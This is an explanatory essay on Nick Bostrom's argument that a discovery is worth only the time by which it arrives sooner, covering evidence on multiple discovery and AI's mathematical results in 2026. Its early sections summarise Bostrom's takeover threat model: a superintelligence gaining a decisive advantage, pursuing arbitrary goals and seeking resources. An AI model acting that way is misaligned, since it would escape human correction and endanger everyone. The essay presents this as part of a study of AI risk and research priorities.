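# Bostrom's Fields Medal argument: what it is worth to make a discovery sooner

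## The passage in Superintelligence and the argument it makes

Bostrom's Fields Medal argument concerns what discoveries are worth and what very talented people should work on. The Fields Medal is the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and the International Mathematical Union awards it every four years to up to four people under 40. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that a discovery's value to the world is only the value of having the result earlier. Some medallists may therefore have spent their talent on problems that could have waited.

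Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher with a background in theoretical physics, computational neuroscience and logic. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was a professor at Oxford from 2008 to 2024 and directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre there, from 2005 until it closed in April 2024.

Most of *Superintelligence* is about machines that might come to outthink people. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains (p. 22). An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to that level from a modest starting point, for instance by a system that keeps redesigning itself (p. 29). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life that began on Earth, or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically (p. 115). He fears that the default result of an intelligence explosion would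 be an existential catastrophe, because the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, could have almost any final goal, and would probably want resources whatever its goal was (pp. 115–116).

The "control problem" is how to make such a system do what its makers want. Bostrom holds that somebody has to solve it before the first superintelligence exists, because nobody could correct a system that already had more power than people (p. 129). In the preface he calls it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence will arrive this century (p. vii), but he does not claim that it is close.

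### A joke about medallists

The last chapter of *Superintelligence*, "Crunch time", is about what people should do. Its opening section, "Philosophy with a deadline", is about a page long (pp. 255–256) and starts with a joke that Bostrom credits to an unnamed colleague. According to the joke, a Fields Medal indicates two things about the winner: "that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't." Bostrom calls this harsh but thinks it hints at a truth. Some readers objected to that judgement at once.

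Bostrom's explanation begins with an unusual definition of a discovery as an act that moves the arrival of information from a later date to an earlier one. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem in 2030 that somebody else would have proved in 2034. The world would have had the theorem from 2034 onward anyway, so the time gained is four years. Whatever good came of having the theorem during those years is the mathematician's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened because of the proof and what would have happened without it. Even if the theorem is very deep and finding it first took extraordinary skill, that doesn't make the four years worth more.

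Katja Grace pointed out in *Superintelligence 29* (2015), the last instalment of an online reading group on the book, that the person who would have found the proof later does something else instead. The example leaves out that other work, which a full account of the discovery's value would have to include.

Bostrom allows that getting a result even slightly sooner can be immensely valuable. He finds this most plausible when people use the result at once, either for a practical purpose or as a foundation for more theory. In the theoretical case, he requires that the further work itself be both important and urgent. With this condition he answers a reply that a pure mathematician might make, that a theorem is valuable because other theorems build on it. If a lemma leads only to a theorem, and the theorem only to another theorem, having the lemma early is worth little unless something further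 along the chain is needed soon.

He then considers opportunity cost, the value of the best thing a person could have done instead. He weighs the time gained on a famous problem against what "a world-class mathematical mind" could have produced by working on something else. Bostrom suspects that some problems attract such people mainly because they are famously hard. In those cases, he writes, the medal might show that the winner spent their life on the wrong problem.

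The argument does not require a low opinion of mathematics. Bostrom asks only whether it was important to publish the medallist's result early, and leaves open whether the result itself is important, for its own sake or otherwise. He also grants that the world would arguably be less glorious if nobody studied metaphysics, cosmology or string theory (p. 256).

### Leaving the old questions to better minds

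The argument so far does not depend on artificial intelligence. Bostrom brings it in when he extends the criticism to academic philosophy. He argues that a superintelligence, or even a moderately enhanced human, would answer fundamental questions in science and philosophy better than today's thinkers can. He therefore suggests leaving some of the "eternal questions" to "our hopefully more competent successors" and working in the meantime to make it more likely that there will be such successors (p. 256).

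Earlier in the book, Bostrom speculated that philosophy moves slowly because the human brain is badly suited to it, and compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs (pp. 58–59). Readers who take that comparison seriously will find the proposal to wait natural.

The prospect of superintelligence also reduces the time gained by a mathematical discovery, even one that no living rival could have made. Bostrom does not put this in numbers, but suppose a problem would take human mathematicians another 200 years, and machines that could solve it quickly will arrive in 50. A prodigy who solves it today has brought the answer forward by about 50 years, not 200.

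Bostrom's measure of a discovery applies to the work he recommends as well as the work he criticises, but it gives a very different answer for the control problem. A solution that is ready a year before the first superintelligence could determine how the future goes, while the same solution a year later might be useless. A small gain in time can therefore be worth an enormous amount, but only if the solution would otherwise have come too late and now comes in time. If safety researchers were going to finish ten years early anyway, helping them finish eleven years early would add little.

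Bostrom prepares for this argument in the previous chapter. He observes that scientists facing a funding cut often protest that the cut is futile because others will do the research anyway, yet almost nobody raises that objection to a funding increase (p. 229). He thinks that even if every feasible technology will eventually be developed, it still matters when, by whom and in what context (p. 230). More years before superintelligence would also mean more progress on the control problem, which researchers had only recently recognised (p. 231).

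All of this assumes that useful work on the problem is possible now. Grace's post quotes an interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who denied it. Ng compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars, which might be a real problem in hundreds of years but which he saw no productive way to work on yet. A participant in the reading group replied that overpopulation on Mars would come with clear warning, whereas the moment when safety research becomes feasible might not be obvious and might come too late. That reply seems right. Ng's evidence is also weaker now, since he relied partly on the poor performance of translation programs, which were trained on far more text than any person had read but still translated far worse than people.

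### The argument in four premises

Bostrom does not set the argument out formally, but it comes down to four premises:

1. A discovery is worth what having it earlier is worth.
2. Many celebrated results would have come soon anyway.
3. The people who found them could have done more good by using the same talent elsewhere.
4. Some problems need a solution before an intelligence explosion, while others can wait.

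The conclusion is that some of the best minds should move to the problems that cannot wait.

Premise 1 proposes a way to measure value, and historical evidence alone could not settle it. Premise 2 is a factual claim, and it is the premise Bostrom supports least. He writes only that if somebody else would soon have solved the problem, the work probably did not benefit the world much. He names no medallist or theorem and estimates no dates. The "many" in premise 2 is stronger than his own phrase, "at least in some cases". A weaker version would still support his conclusion, but it would apply to fewer people.

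Premise 3 assumes that mathematical talent carries over to other work. Bostrom makes this easier to accept by asking theorists to take up different theoretical problems, which is a smaller change than moving into politics or management.

A reader can accept some of the premises without the others. Someone might agree that only the time gained counts and still think that a particular proof came fifty years sooner than it otherwise would have, in which case the medallist did well. Premise 4 points the argument towards AI, so someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 but doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming might conclude that mathematicians should work on malaria.

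### What the endnotes take back

Two endnotes on page 304 soften the argument considerably. In the first, Bostrom acknowledges that some research is worthwhile apart from what it discovers, for example because it entertains, educates, accredits or uplifts the people who do it. This limits premise 1 to the value of results. If a doctoral student learns to think clearly by proving a minor theorem, that benefit doesn't depend on when somebody else would have proved it.

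In the second, he denies that he wants everybody to give up pure mathematics or philosophy. He does not think these fields are especially wasteful compared with the rest of academia or society, and he thinks it "probably very good" that some people can follow their curiosity without any thought of usefulness. His suggestion applies "at the margin", that is, to whether a field should have a few more or fewer people. If a thousand people work on pure mathematics, one can believe that the world would be better off if ten of them worked elsewhere and still believe that losing all thousand would be a disaster.

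Bostrom also tells these few people that their own intellectual performances may become obsolete in the foreseeable future, which gives them a specific reason to reconsider. He writes that some of the best minds, on realising this, "might" want to turn to theoretical problems where a slightly earlier solution makes a difference. Unlike the colleague, whose joke passed judgement on people who had already won the medal, Bostrom uses the endnote to advise people who still have a choice to make. His advice resembles the career advice of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

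### How to choose a problem

In the next section of the chapter (pp. 256–257), Bostrom explains how to tell which problems fit this advice. A problem should be important and also urgent, meaning that people need the solution before the intelligence explosion.

Bostrom next warns that solving some problems does harm. Certain technical problems in AI may be of this kind, because solving them would speed up the arrival of powerful machines more than it would advance the methods of controlling them. In the terms of premise 1, the world is better off receiving this information late. Since it is hard to know in advance which problems are harmful to solve, he prefers problems that are "robustly positive-value", meaning that a solution would help across a wide range of scenarios. He also wants to use means that people with very different moral views could accept.

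The remaining test is elasticity, or how much an extra unit of effort achieves. Bostrom's examples of goals that fail this test are kindness and world peace. More kindness would be important, urgent and almost certainly good, but nobody has a breakthrough idea for producing it. Many people already work towards world peace, and the obstacles are formidable, so a few more people would be unlikely to make much difference.

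Participants in Grace's reading group questioned the preference for robustness. One thought it looked like ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid options with unknown odds even when they are better on average. Preferring robustness can mean rejecting the project with the highest expected benefit in favour of one that merely looks good in more scenarios. The same participant suggested in its defence that people may systematically overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms, and that a demand for robustness would correct for this. Bostrom does not make this argument himself, but it suits his outlook, since he worries a great deal that a single overlooked consideration could make a well-meant project harmful (p. 257).

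Strategic analysis and capacity building do best on Bostrom's tests. Strategic analysis is the search for ideas that could change people's view of which outcomes to aim for. Capacity building includes recruiting able and conscientious people and forming a network of well-informed donors (pp. 257–258). He places technical research on AI safety after these, as one of several more specific aims, and cautions that some of it could also help people build dangerous systems faster (pp. 258–259).

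This is a slightly odd conclusion for the argument. Organising donors does not require a world-class mathematician. Strategic analysis does require difficult original thinking, as Bostrom says, but he gives no particular reason to expect mathematicians to be good at it. Of the work he lists, technical safety research seems the most natural fit for a medallist, but he says little in the chapter about what a mathematician would do there.

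### An earlier version

Parts of the argument go back to *Predictions from Philosophy?: How philosophers could make themselves useful* (Bostrom, 1997), a manuscript that Bostrom wrote at the London School of Economics and later listed in the book's bibliography (p. 306). In it, he argued that technological change was making many factual questions urgent and that philosophers were well placed to help answer them. He called for polymaths who would learn enough science to think about the future of humanity, and described the questions as worthy of "first-class intellects". One of his topics was superintelligence, which he thought more likely than not to arrive within 40 years.

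Bostrom had earlier expected some of the old problems of philosophy to become practical. For example, people's beliefs about consciousness and personal identity would affect whether they agreed to have their minds copied into computers, so those questions would matter for predicting the future. But by 2014 he was proposing to leave some of philosophy's eternal questions to successors.

The manuscript ends with a suggestion that readers might do the most good by making their work relevant to the future of technology, which already sounds like career advice. But it does not describe a discovery as a change in when something becomes known, nor does it imply that a philosopher who solved an old problem would have wasted the effort. In 1997 Bostrom said he was not denying the worth of traditional philosophy and only wanted to add new tasks to it.

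## What it is worth to have a discovery sooner

Premise 1, that a discovery is worth what having it earlier is worth, is easier to test as a sum. Let B(t) be the benefit of having a result in year t. If a mathematician finds the result in year s, and somebody else would otherwise have found it in year e, the discovery is worth

B(s) + B(s + 1) + … + B(e − 1)

The sum covers only the time gained. The benefits can be of any kind. Someone who thinks knowledge is good for its own sake can give B(t) a positive value in every year that people know the theorem, even if nobody uses it. Practical benefits usually start later.

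Suppose a theorem has no use until year 30, when engineers begin to build a device that needs it, and that it yields $10 million a year from then on. The starting date depends on the price of computer chips, which mathematicians can't influence. If someone proves the theorem in year 0 and a rival would have proved it in year 5, the early proof adds nothing, because the theorem would have been ready by year 30 either way. If the rival would have proved it in year 35, the engineers would have had to wait five years, so the early proof is worth $50 million. The proof comes 35 years sooner, but only the last five of those years bring in money. Economists would usually lower the figure, because they value a future dollar less than a present one. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the $50 million is worth about $19 million in year 0.

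The calculation is different for a problem with a deadline. Suppose a solution is worth V if it arrives before some event and nothing if it arrives afterwards, and nobody knows when the event will happen. Finding the solution two years sooner makes a difference only if the event falls within those two years. If the chance of that is 4% for each year, finding it sooner is worth 8% of V. If V is more than $625 million, that is worth more than having the theorem 35 years sooner. Bostrom thinks the control problem has this kind of deadline, and that V is the value of humanity's whole future.

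People who reject premise 1 mostly argue either that B(t) is much larger than it looks or that the sum leaves out something research produces.

### Results that other results depend on

A theorem's value includes the value of later results that depend on it. If a hundred later results depend on the theorem, and each would yield $10 million a year, a five-year delay costs $5 billion. Bostrom accepts this kind of argument only where the later work is both important and urgent. Urgency is a slightly stronger condition than the calculation requires, because if the later work would bring some benefit every year, each year of delay loses a year's benefit even when there is no deadline.

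But proving the theorem sooner speeds up all hundred results only if nothing else is delaying them. If one of them also needs a faster computer that arrives in year 10, proving the theorem in year 0 instead of year 5 does not make that result arrive any sooner.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws a curve of how well humanity is doing at each moment and takes the value of the future to be the area under it. An act that changes the curve is worth the area between the old curve and the new one. The sum above is a small case of the same idea, comparing the curve for a world that gets the theorem in year s with the curve for a world that gets it in year e. The effect of the earlier discovery ends in year e if the curves meet again then, but it lasts longer if the later discovery also delays everything built on the theorem.

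In an online exchange about this framework, a reader questioned whether such gaps last. The example was James Clerk Maxwell, the nineteenth-century physicist who worked out the laws of electromagnetism. Both sides accepted that somebody else would probably have found the laws later, but Ord answered that discoveries that build on them would then have come later too. He doubted that Maxwell's counterfactual impact would reach zero until people had discovered practically everything that builds on electromagnetism, though he agreed it could easily shrink over time. The reader asked why it would not be practically zero after a few decades or centuries. Ord said he would welcome attempts to measure such lasting effects, which lay outside his fields.

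The disagreement seems to depend on whether a field catches up after a late discovery. If physicists had got Maxwell's laws ten years later, they might have had better instruments and more colleagues by then, and so might have made the next discoveries faster. In that case the delay would eventually disappear. If every later step took as long as it would have taken anyway, physics would stay ten years behind until there was nothing left to discover. Neither side had data on which is more common.

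Even a permanent lead can be worth nothing. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, imagines that all kinds of progress move a year ahead, because if only some fields advanced, the others would probably hold them back. Suppose that the present year is worth 1 unit, that life keeps getting better, and that the last year of human history will be worth 5. A world that jumps ahead by a year skips the year worth 1. If humanity still ends on the same date, people get an extra year at the end worth at least 5, for a net gain of at least 4 units. If the end also comes a year sooner, for instance because people will die of something they invent, the result is a net loss of 1 unit.

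Ord concludes that the case for advancing progress depends on a question that hardly anyone can answer. He thinks economists have often overlooked it because they assume that value itself counts for less the later it comes. *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a forum discussion, quotes him describing the resulting argument as "one based on impatience".

Few theorems advance civilisation as a whole. But the more that depends on a theorem, the closer an early proof comes to advancing progress in general, and the more the value of that early proof depends on what else it speeds up. Someone who defends pure mathematics as the foundation of everything therefore faces Ord's problem too. Ord suggests either learning more about how progress affects the risk of extinction or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, and the second is close to what Bostrom asks of mathematicians.

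### Uses that nobody foresaw

Readers who discussed Bostrom's joke online in 2014 objected that nobody can fill in B(t) in advance. One wrote that progress in mathematics expands what people can think, since people once had no concept of a set, calculus or chaos theory. Another applied this to ethics. A formula for calculating how much a physical system suffers, given a description of it, would probably involve mathematical objects that nobody has invented yet, so this reader thought philosophers would be wasting their time if they looked for it before they had the language.

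That is a good objection, because it applies to Bostrom's preferred problems as much as to anyone else's. If the control problem needs mathematics that does not exist yet, a pure mathematician may be working on that mathematics without knowing it is needed.

Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) likewise write in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that some mathematical ideas become tools for the whole population decades or centuries later. They give no example, but number theory has one. In 1763 Leonhard Euler published a theorem about the remainders left when powers of a number are divided by another number. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used it to design RSA, an encryption method that lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. RSA later protected a great deal of internet traffic.

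It is much harder to see how the date of the theorem mattered. RSA needed computers and the idea of encrypting with a public key, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published only in 1976. If somebody had proved Euler's theorem in 1663, or in 1963, RSA would probably have appeared at about the same time. If nobody had proved it by 1977, RSA's inventors would have had to prove it themselves, which would probably not have taken long, since the proof is about a page. The case confirms that people cannot foresee uses, but it also fits Bostrom's view of discoveries, because when a theorem goes unused for two centuries, the date of its first use has usually depended on something other than the theorem.

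Two points still support the objection. First, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman drew on a subject that generations of mathematicians had developed and taught, and without it they might not have known what to look for. That is a reason to keep number theory going, but Bostrom's advice concerns only a few people at the margin. Second, a mathematician who has no idea what a theorem is for should still not put its value at zero. If, in the first example, there were one chance in ten that the engineers could use the theorem from year 0, proving it in year 0 instead of year 5 would be worth a tenth of $50 million, or $5 million, on average.

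If nobody can predict which results will prove valuable, the average return on science might be the best guide. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Matt Clancy, an economist who ran grantmaking on innovation policy at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a figure of $70 in social value for every dollar spent on science. He gave an illustration with partly invented numbers. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science. If better institutions made that spending 10% more effective, that would be like spending another $36 billion, worth about $2.5 trillion a year at $70 per dollar.

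At the same rate, a mathematician who costs $200,000 a year would be worth $14 million a year, and an alternative career would have to be very valuable to beat that. But the $70 per dollar is an average over all of science, much of which is life science, so we can't conclude from it that another theorem in pure mathematics is worth as much as another result in medicine.

Clancy's main concern in the interview is that unforeseen uses can also be harmful. He imagines that science runs 10% faster for ten years and so ends up about a year ahead. A cheap method of genetic engineering then arrives in year nine instead of year ten, and someone uses it to make a pandemic. If AI that can prevent this arrives in year ten, the method is dangerous only during the year gained. In the sum, B(9) is then negative and might outweigh all the other terms. He also points out that video games created the demand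 for fast parallel chips, that people put the world's text online for other reasons, and that the two together made large language models possible. So not knowing a theorem's uses is a reason to put a wide range on its value, but not by itself a reason to raise the estimate.

### Understanding and trained people

Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He started with cubes, a case Euler had proved more than 200 years earlier, and looked at the differences between successive ones. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. Gowers noticed that something similar happens with every power, and when he was taught about difference sequences years later, he understood them much better for having played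 with them. He discovered nothing new, so no discovery came sooner. But the effort was obviously worth something, and Gowers later won a Fields Medal.

This kind of benefit is central to the declaration that the 25 medallists published on 11 September 2026. Joseph Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, that same week. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also often choose problems to develop their students' skills. Tao and the other signatories fear that companies racing to produce answers will cut this process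 short.

Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, is less gloomy about AI but also thinks that answers are only part of mathematics. He thinks that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast network of conjectures about numbers and symmetry, would not have "solved number theory", just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry.

Bostrom suspected that famously hard problems draw mathematicians away from what matters. Now 25 Fields Medal winners agree that solving such problems was never the point, though they disagree with him about what the point is.

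Not every mathematician shares their view. Gowers describes a spectrum, from people who want understanding so that they can solve problems to people who solve problems in order to understand. He belongs to the first group and does not want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees in his reply that understanding matters more than results, but objects that mathematicians' own institutions have always rewarded papers (*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

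A defender of premise 1 can reply that understanding can also arrive sooner. If a medallist's proof introduced a new way of thinking, a rival's proof four years later might have introduced the same one, in which case the world gained that understanding four years sooner. This seems right for published ideas but works less well for people. Pavel Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, list four functions of mathematics: it discovers fundamental truths, forms part of human culture, provides tools for applications and develops people's ability to think. The sum works well enough for truths and tools. But a student who learns to think clearly this year is not bringing forward clear thinking that someone else would have done later, and a culture needs people to maintain it continually.

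Gowers illustrates how much depends on such people with a thought experiment in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a post he wrote in July 2026 to explain why he had not signed an earlier statement on mathematics and AI. He asks readers to imagine a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers survive, but nobody knows what to do with them, and reviving the tradition takes decades. He then imagines a world with AI in which people lose the motivation to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature has grown enormously, and no community of people understands it.

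In both cases the world still has all the information it had before, and in the second it has far more, but the benefit of having it has mostly gone, at least for human understanding. So B(t) depends on whether anybody can use the result in year t. Defining discovery as the earlier arrival of information leaves that out. So someone who explains a difficult proof well may also add as much to the sum as the person who found it. Gowers suggests that if one person gets an AI to solve an important problem and another digests and explains the solution, the second person should get most of the credit.

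It is unclear how much this helps pure mathematics against Bostrom. The pandemic kills everybody, whereas he wants to move only a few people, and he had already set aside education and other benefits apart from results. Students can also learn to think by working on urgent problems. An 11-year-old can learn from a problem that Euler solved, so the training does not seem to require a famous or open problem. Anyone defending a medallist's choice of problem on these grounds has to show that it taught people more than another hard problem would have.

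Gowers also doubts that explaining will remain a human job. He asks why a future AI could not write the ideal textbook for each reader, and *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will take a leading role in mathematical understanding as well as in proofs. If it can, people could have waited for AI to provide the understanding too. Etingof and Gerovitch reply that the cultural function of mathematics is "irreducibly human". That is plausible for people who value taking part in mathematics, but less so for those who mainly want its benefits.

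### When the discovery is superintelligence itself

*Superintelligence* treats extra years before the first superintelligence mainly as time to work on the control problem. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also takes into account what is lost by waiting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ageing and disease, which a superintelligence might cure. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

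A rough calculation shows why delay matters on this view. A little under 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would have saved those people, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 1 percentage point. Bostrom's models also account for safety progress, discounting and differences in quality of life, and he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the models' settings, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

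These results depend heavily on whose interests count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the impersonal perspective, which includes everyone who might live later, and Bostrom says a full judgement would have to include other factors too. If a catastrophe would also prevent countless future people from living, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify waiting a year.

In the deadline example, a safety solution two years sooner was worth 8% of V because the event might come first. The paper adds that if the developers refuse to go ahead until they have the solution, the researcher who finds it two years sooner also lets people have superintelligence two years sooner. The sum should then include everyone superintelligence would save in those two years.

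## Whether the result would have come anyway

The value of an early discovery depends on when somebody else would have found the result, which nobody can observe. According to Premise 2, many celebrated results would have been found by somebody else soon after their actual discovery. Sociologists and economists have collected some evidence on this. Since 2026, the other discoverer might also be a machine.

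In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes a related assumption that he calls the technological completion conjecture. He thinks that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This resembles premise 2 but includes no dates. The matching claim in mathematics is trivially true, because a computer could list all possible proofs in order of length, check each one, and eventually reach a proof of any theorem that has one. For most interesting theorems, this would probably take longer than the remaining life of the sun.

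### Discoveries with more than one discoverer

Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. If Bell had never lived, people would have had the telephone at almost the same time. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, gives several similar cases. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s.

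In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University published a list of 148 multiple discoveries, which are results that two or more people found independently. In most cases the discoverers were less than a decade or so apart, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. *A collection of existing parts* explains that people build new ideas out of existing ones, so several people can make the same discovery once the parts are available.

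By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 cases of researchers independently making the same discovery. He suspected that many discoveries with one known discoverer also belonged in this group, because a researcher who reads that someone else has published the result first often drops the project and leaves no record of it.

These lists can't show how common multiple discovery is, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made.

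A rough correction is possible if we assume that the number of people who find a result varies by chance around some average, following the Poisson distribution that statisticians use for rare independent events. Of Merton's cases, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. The ratio of results with three discoverers to results with two should be a third of the average, so the average is about 0.85. The ratio of results with one discoverer to results with two should be 2 divided by the average, or about 2.3, which implies about 420 results with a single discoverer. On these assumptions, roughly four discoveries in ten are multiples.

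That figure could easily be wrong in either direction. It leaves out the projects that people dropped, and counting them would raise it. The calculation also treats all results as equally easy to find, which mathematicians don't believe. If a few results were far beyond everyone else's reach, it would miss them.

### Losing a race by a little

Structural biology has better data. Researchers who determine a protein's three-dimensional shape deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, so a team's work is on record even if another team publishes first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to identify races between teams and compare the winners with the losers. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), they analysed more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017, or about 85 a year. The archive grew by well over 100,000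 structures in that period. Many of those were variants of proteins already solved, but close races still seem to have been a small minority.

Losing teams received 21% fewer citations. In an earlier version of the paper, Hill and Stein (2023) also found that losing made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish. The second number matters more for premise 2 because it means the losers nearly always had something worth publishing. Without the winners, the world would have had almost all the same structures after a short delay. Kellogg Insight also describes rushed results. If a team wins by a few weeks but its structure is worse because it rushed, the world may have gained nothing from the race.

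The implications for mathematics are less clear. Biologists working on a protein structure know what they are looking for, as do mathematicians working on a famous conjecture. But biologists often had established methods that would work on the next protein, while a conjecture usually becomes famous because the established methods fail. If fifty able people have tried a problem and failed, the person who solves it may be many years ahead of them. If, however, somebody has just published a new tool that puts the problem within reach of several people, the solver may be only months ahead.

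### Discoveries that nobody else was near

In 2024 someone asked the readers of an online forum for discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making, the opposite of multiples. The person reasoned that researchers who want a large counterfactual impact should study such cases, and that nobody seemed to have listed them. Suggestions included Claude Shannon's information theory and Albert Einstein's special relativity, but people disputed both in the replies.

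The argument that Shannon's theory would not have come soon anyway was that the closest earlier work was about 20 years old and nobody had come much closer in between. A sceptic answered that Shannon's field accepted the theory, which might mean it was ready for it, and that rivals who were close may never have had a chance to publish. Another participant thought that Shannon's first results might not have been far ahead of their time, but that Shannon had started and largely completed a subfield, which usually takes five to ten people between five and 20 years. If so, Shannon brought the first results forward by only a short time, but the complete theory by much longer.

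One reply quoted Einstein's later judgement that special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of it. General relativity is a better example of a discovery that might have taken much longer without him. It needed mathematics that few physicists knew, and the people who came closest, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, were arguably following Einstein's work.

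Gregor Mendel published the laws of inheritance in 1866, and nobody else found them for 34 years. But biologists ignored his work for most of that time, and several scientists rediscovered the laws around 1900, so genetics would probably have started then without him. The long gap is good evidence that Mendel was far ahead of other biologists, which is also why his early discovery did so little good.

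The mathematician Évariste Galois is a better case. He died in 1832, but his work that led to group theory, the study of symmetry, did not come out until 1846. Other mathematicians made little progress towards it in those 14 years, then built on it once they could read it. The delay was close to an experiment, and it suggests that in 1832 Galois's nearest rival was at least 14 years behind.

Making a discovery much sooner does not guarantee much value. One participant thought that John Conway's surreal numbers, a number system that includes infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, felt more like an invention than a discovery, but that few later discoveries depended on them. Conway might therefore have introduced them decades before anyone else would have, and the time gained might still be worth little.

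The participants chose these cases because they were striking, so the discussion has the opposite bias to Merton's list. Together, the discussion and the list make it close to certain that some celebrated results would have come soon anyway, which is Bostrom's cautious version of premise 2. They do not show whether a particular medallist's theorem was one of those results.

### When machines are the rivals

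Bostrom proposed leaving some old questions to more capable successors, and in mathematics such successors arrived within twelve years. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results by its models on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) classify 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. The average result took about three hours of computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

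djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859. djbinder also ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. At the earlier pace, those 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years.

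Finding a counterexample can be easier than proving that something always holds, but counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-mentioned problems, they made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the results people had produced over the past decade.

AI therefore sets an upper limit on the time gained. Grigori Perelman published a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and declined a Fields Medal for it in 2006. If AI would have proved the conjecture in 2026 without his work, the time gained was at most about 24 years. On the same assumption, the limit is about a year for a theorem from 2025 and 56 years for one from 1970, which is too long to make much difference.

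This limit applies only to problems that AI can solve. OpenAI's models tried about 4,000 problems in the October exercise, and more than nine in ten of them are missing from the list of results. A mathematician who had solved one of those might still have brought the solution forward by many years.

AI can also reach results that people were not looking for. Later in October, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a claim about how slowly any program must solve certain logic problems. Computer scientists had firmly believed the hypothesis for nearly 30 years, according to *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Few people spend years trying to refute a statement that almost everyone in their field believes, so a human disproof may have been a long way off.

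### Twenty months of the Kakeya conjecture

The Kakeya conjecture is about sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. In the plane, the segments can overlap so much that the set has no area. The conjecture is that such a set in n-dimensional space must still have dimension n, where dimension measures how thoroughly a set fills space at very small scales.

Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in February 2025, and Wang won a Fields Medal in 2026, partly for this work. Their proof does not extend directly to four or more dimensions. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 and which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Roughly, the local smoothing conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply but only for a short time. According to 爱范儿, the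 models' proof relied on a new auxiliary differential equation.

The two proofs came about 20 months apart. If the AI proof would have come on the same day even without Wang and Zahl's, and no other person would have proved the theorem first, their proof was worth whatever the world gained from having the theorem for those 20 months.

Wang and Zahl may have gained more or less than 20 months. The gain is the time between their proof and the date when other people or AI, whichever came first, would have proved the same theorem without them. It is less than 20 months if other people were close, but it could be more if the models needed something from Wang and Zahl's work. The AI proof took a different route to a more general theorem, so it may have depended little on the three-dimensional proof. But the models may also have used the two-dimensional case of local smoothing, which Wang proved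 with Larry Guth and Ruixiang Zhang in 2019. Nobody has trained the same models without those papers to see what difference they made.

The answer also depends on what counts as having a result. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. If the benefit begins only when people understand a proof, Wang and Zahl may have gained more than 20 months.

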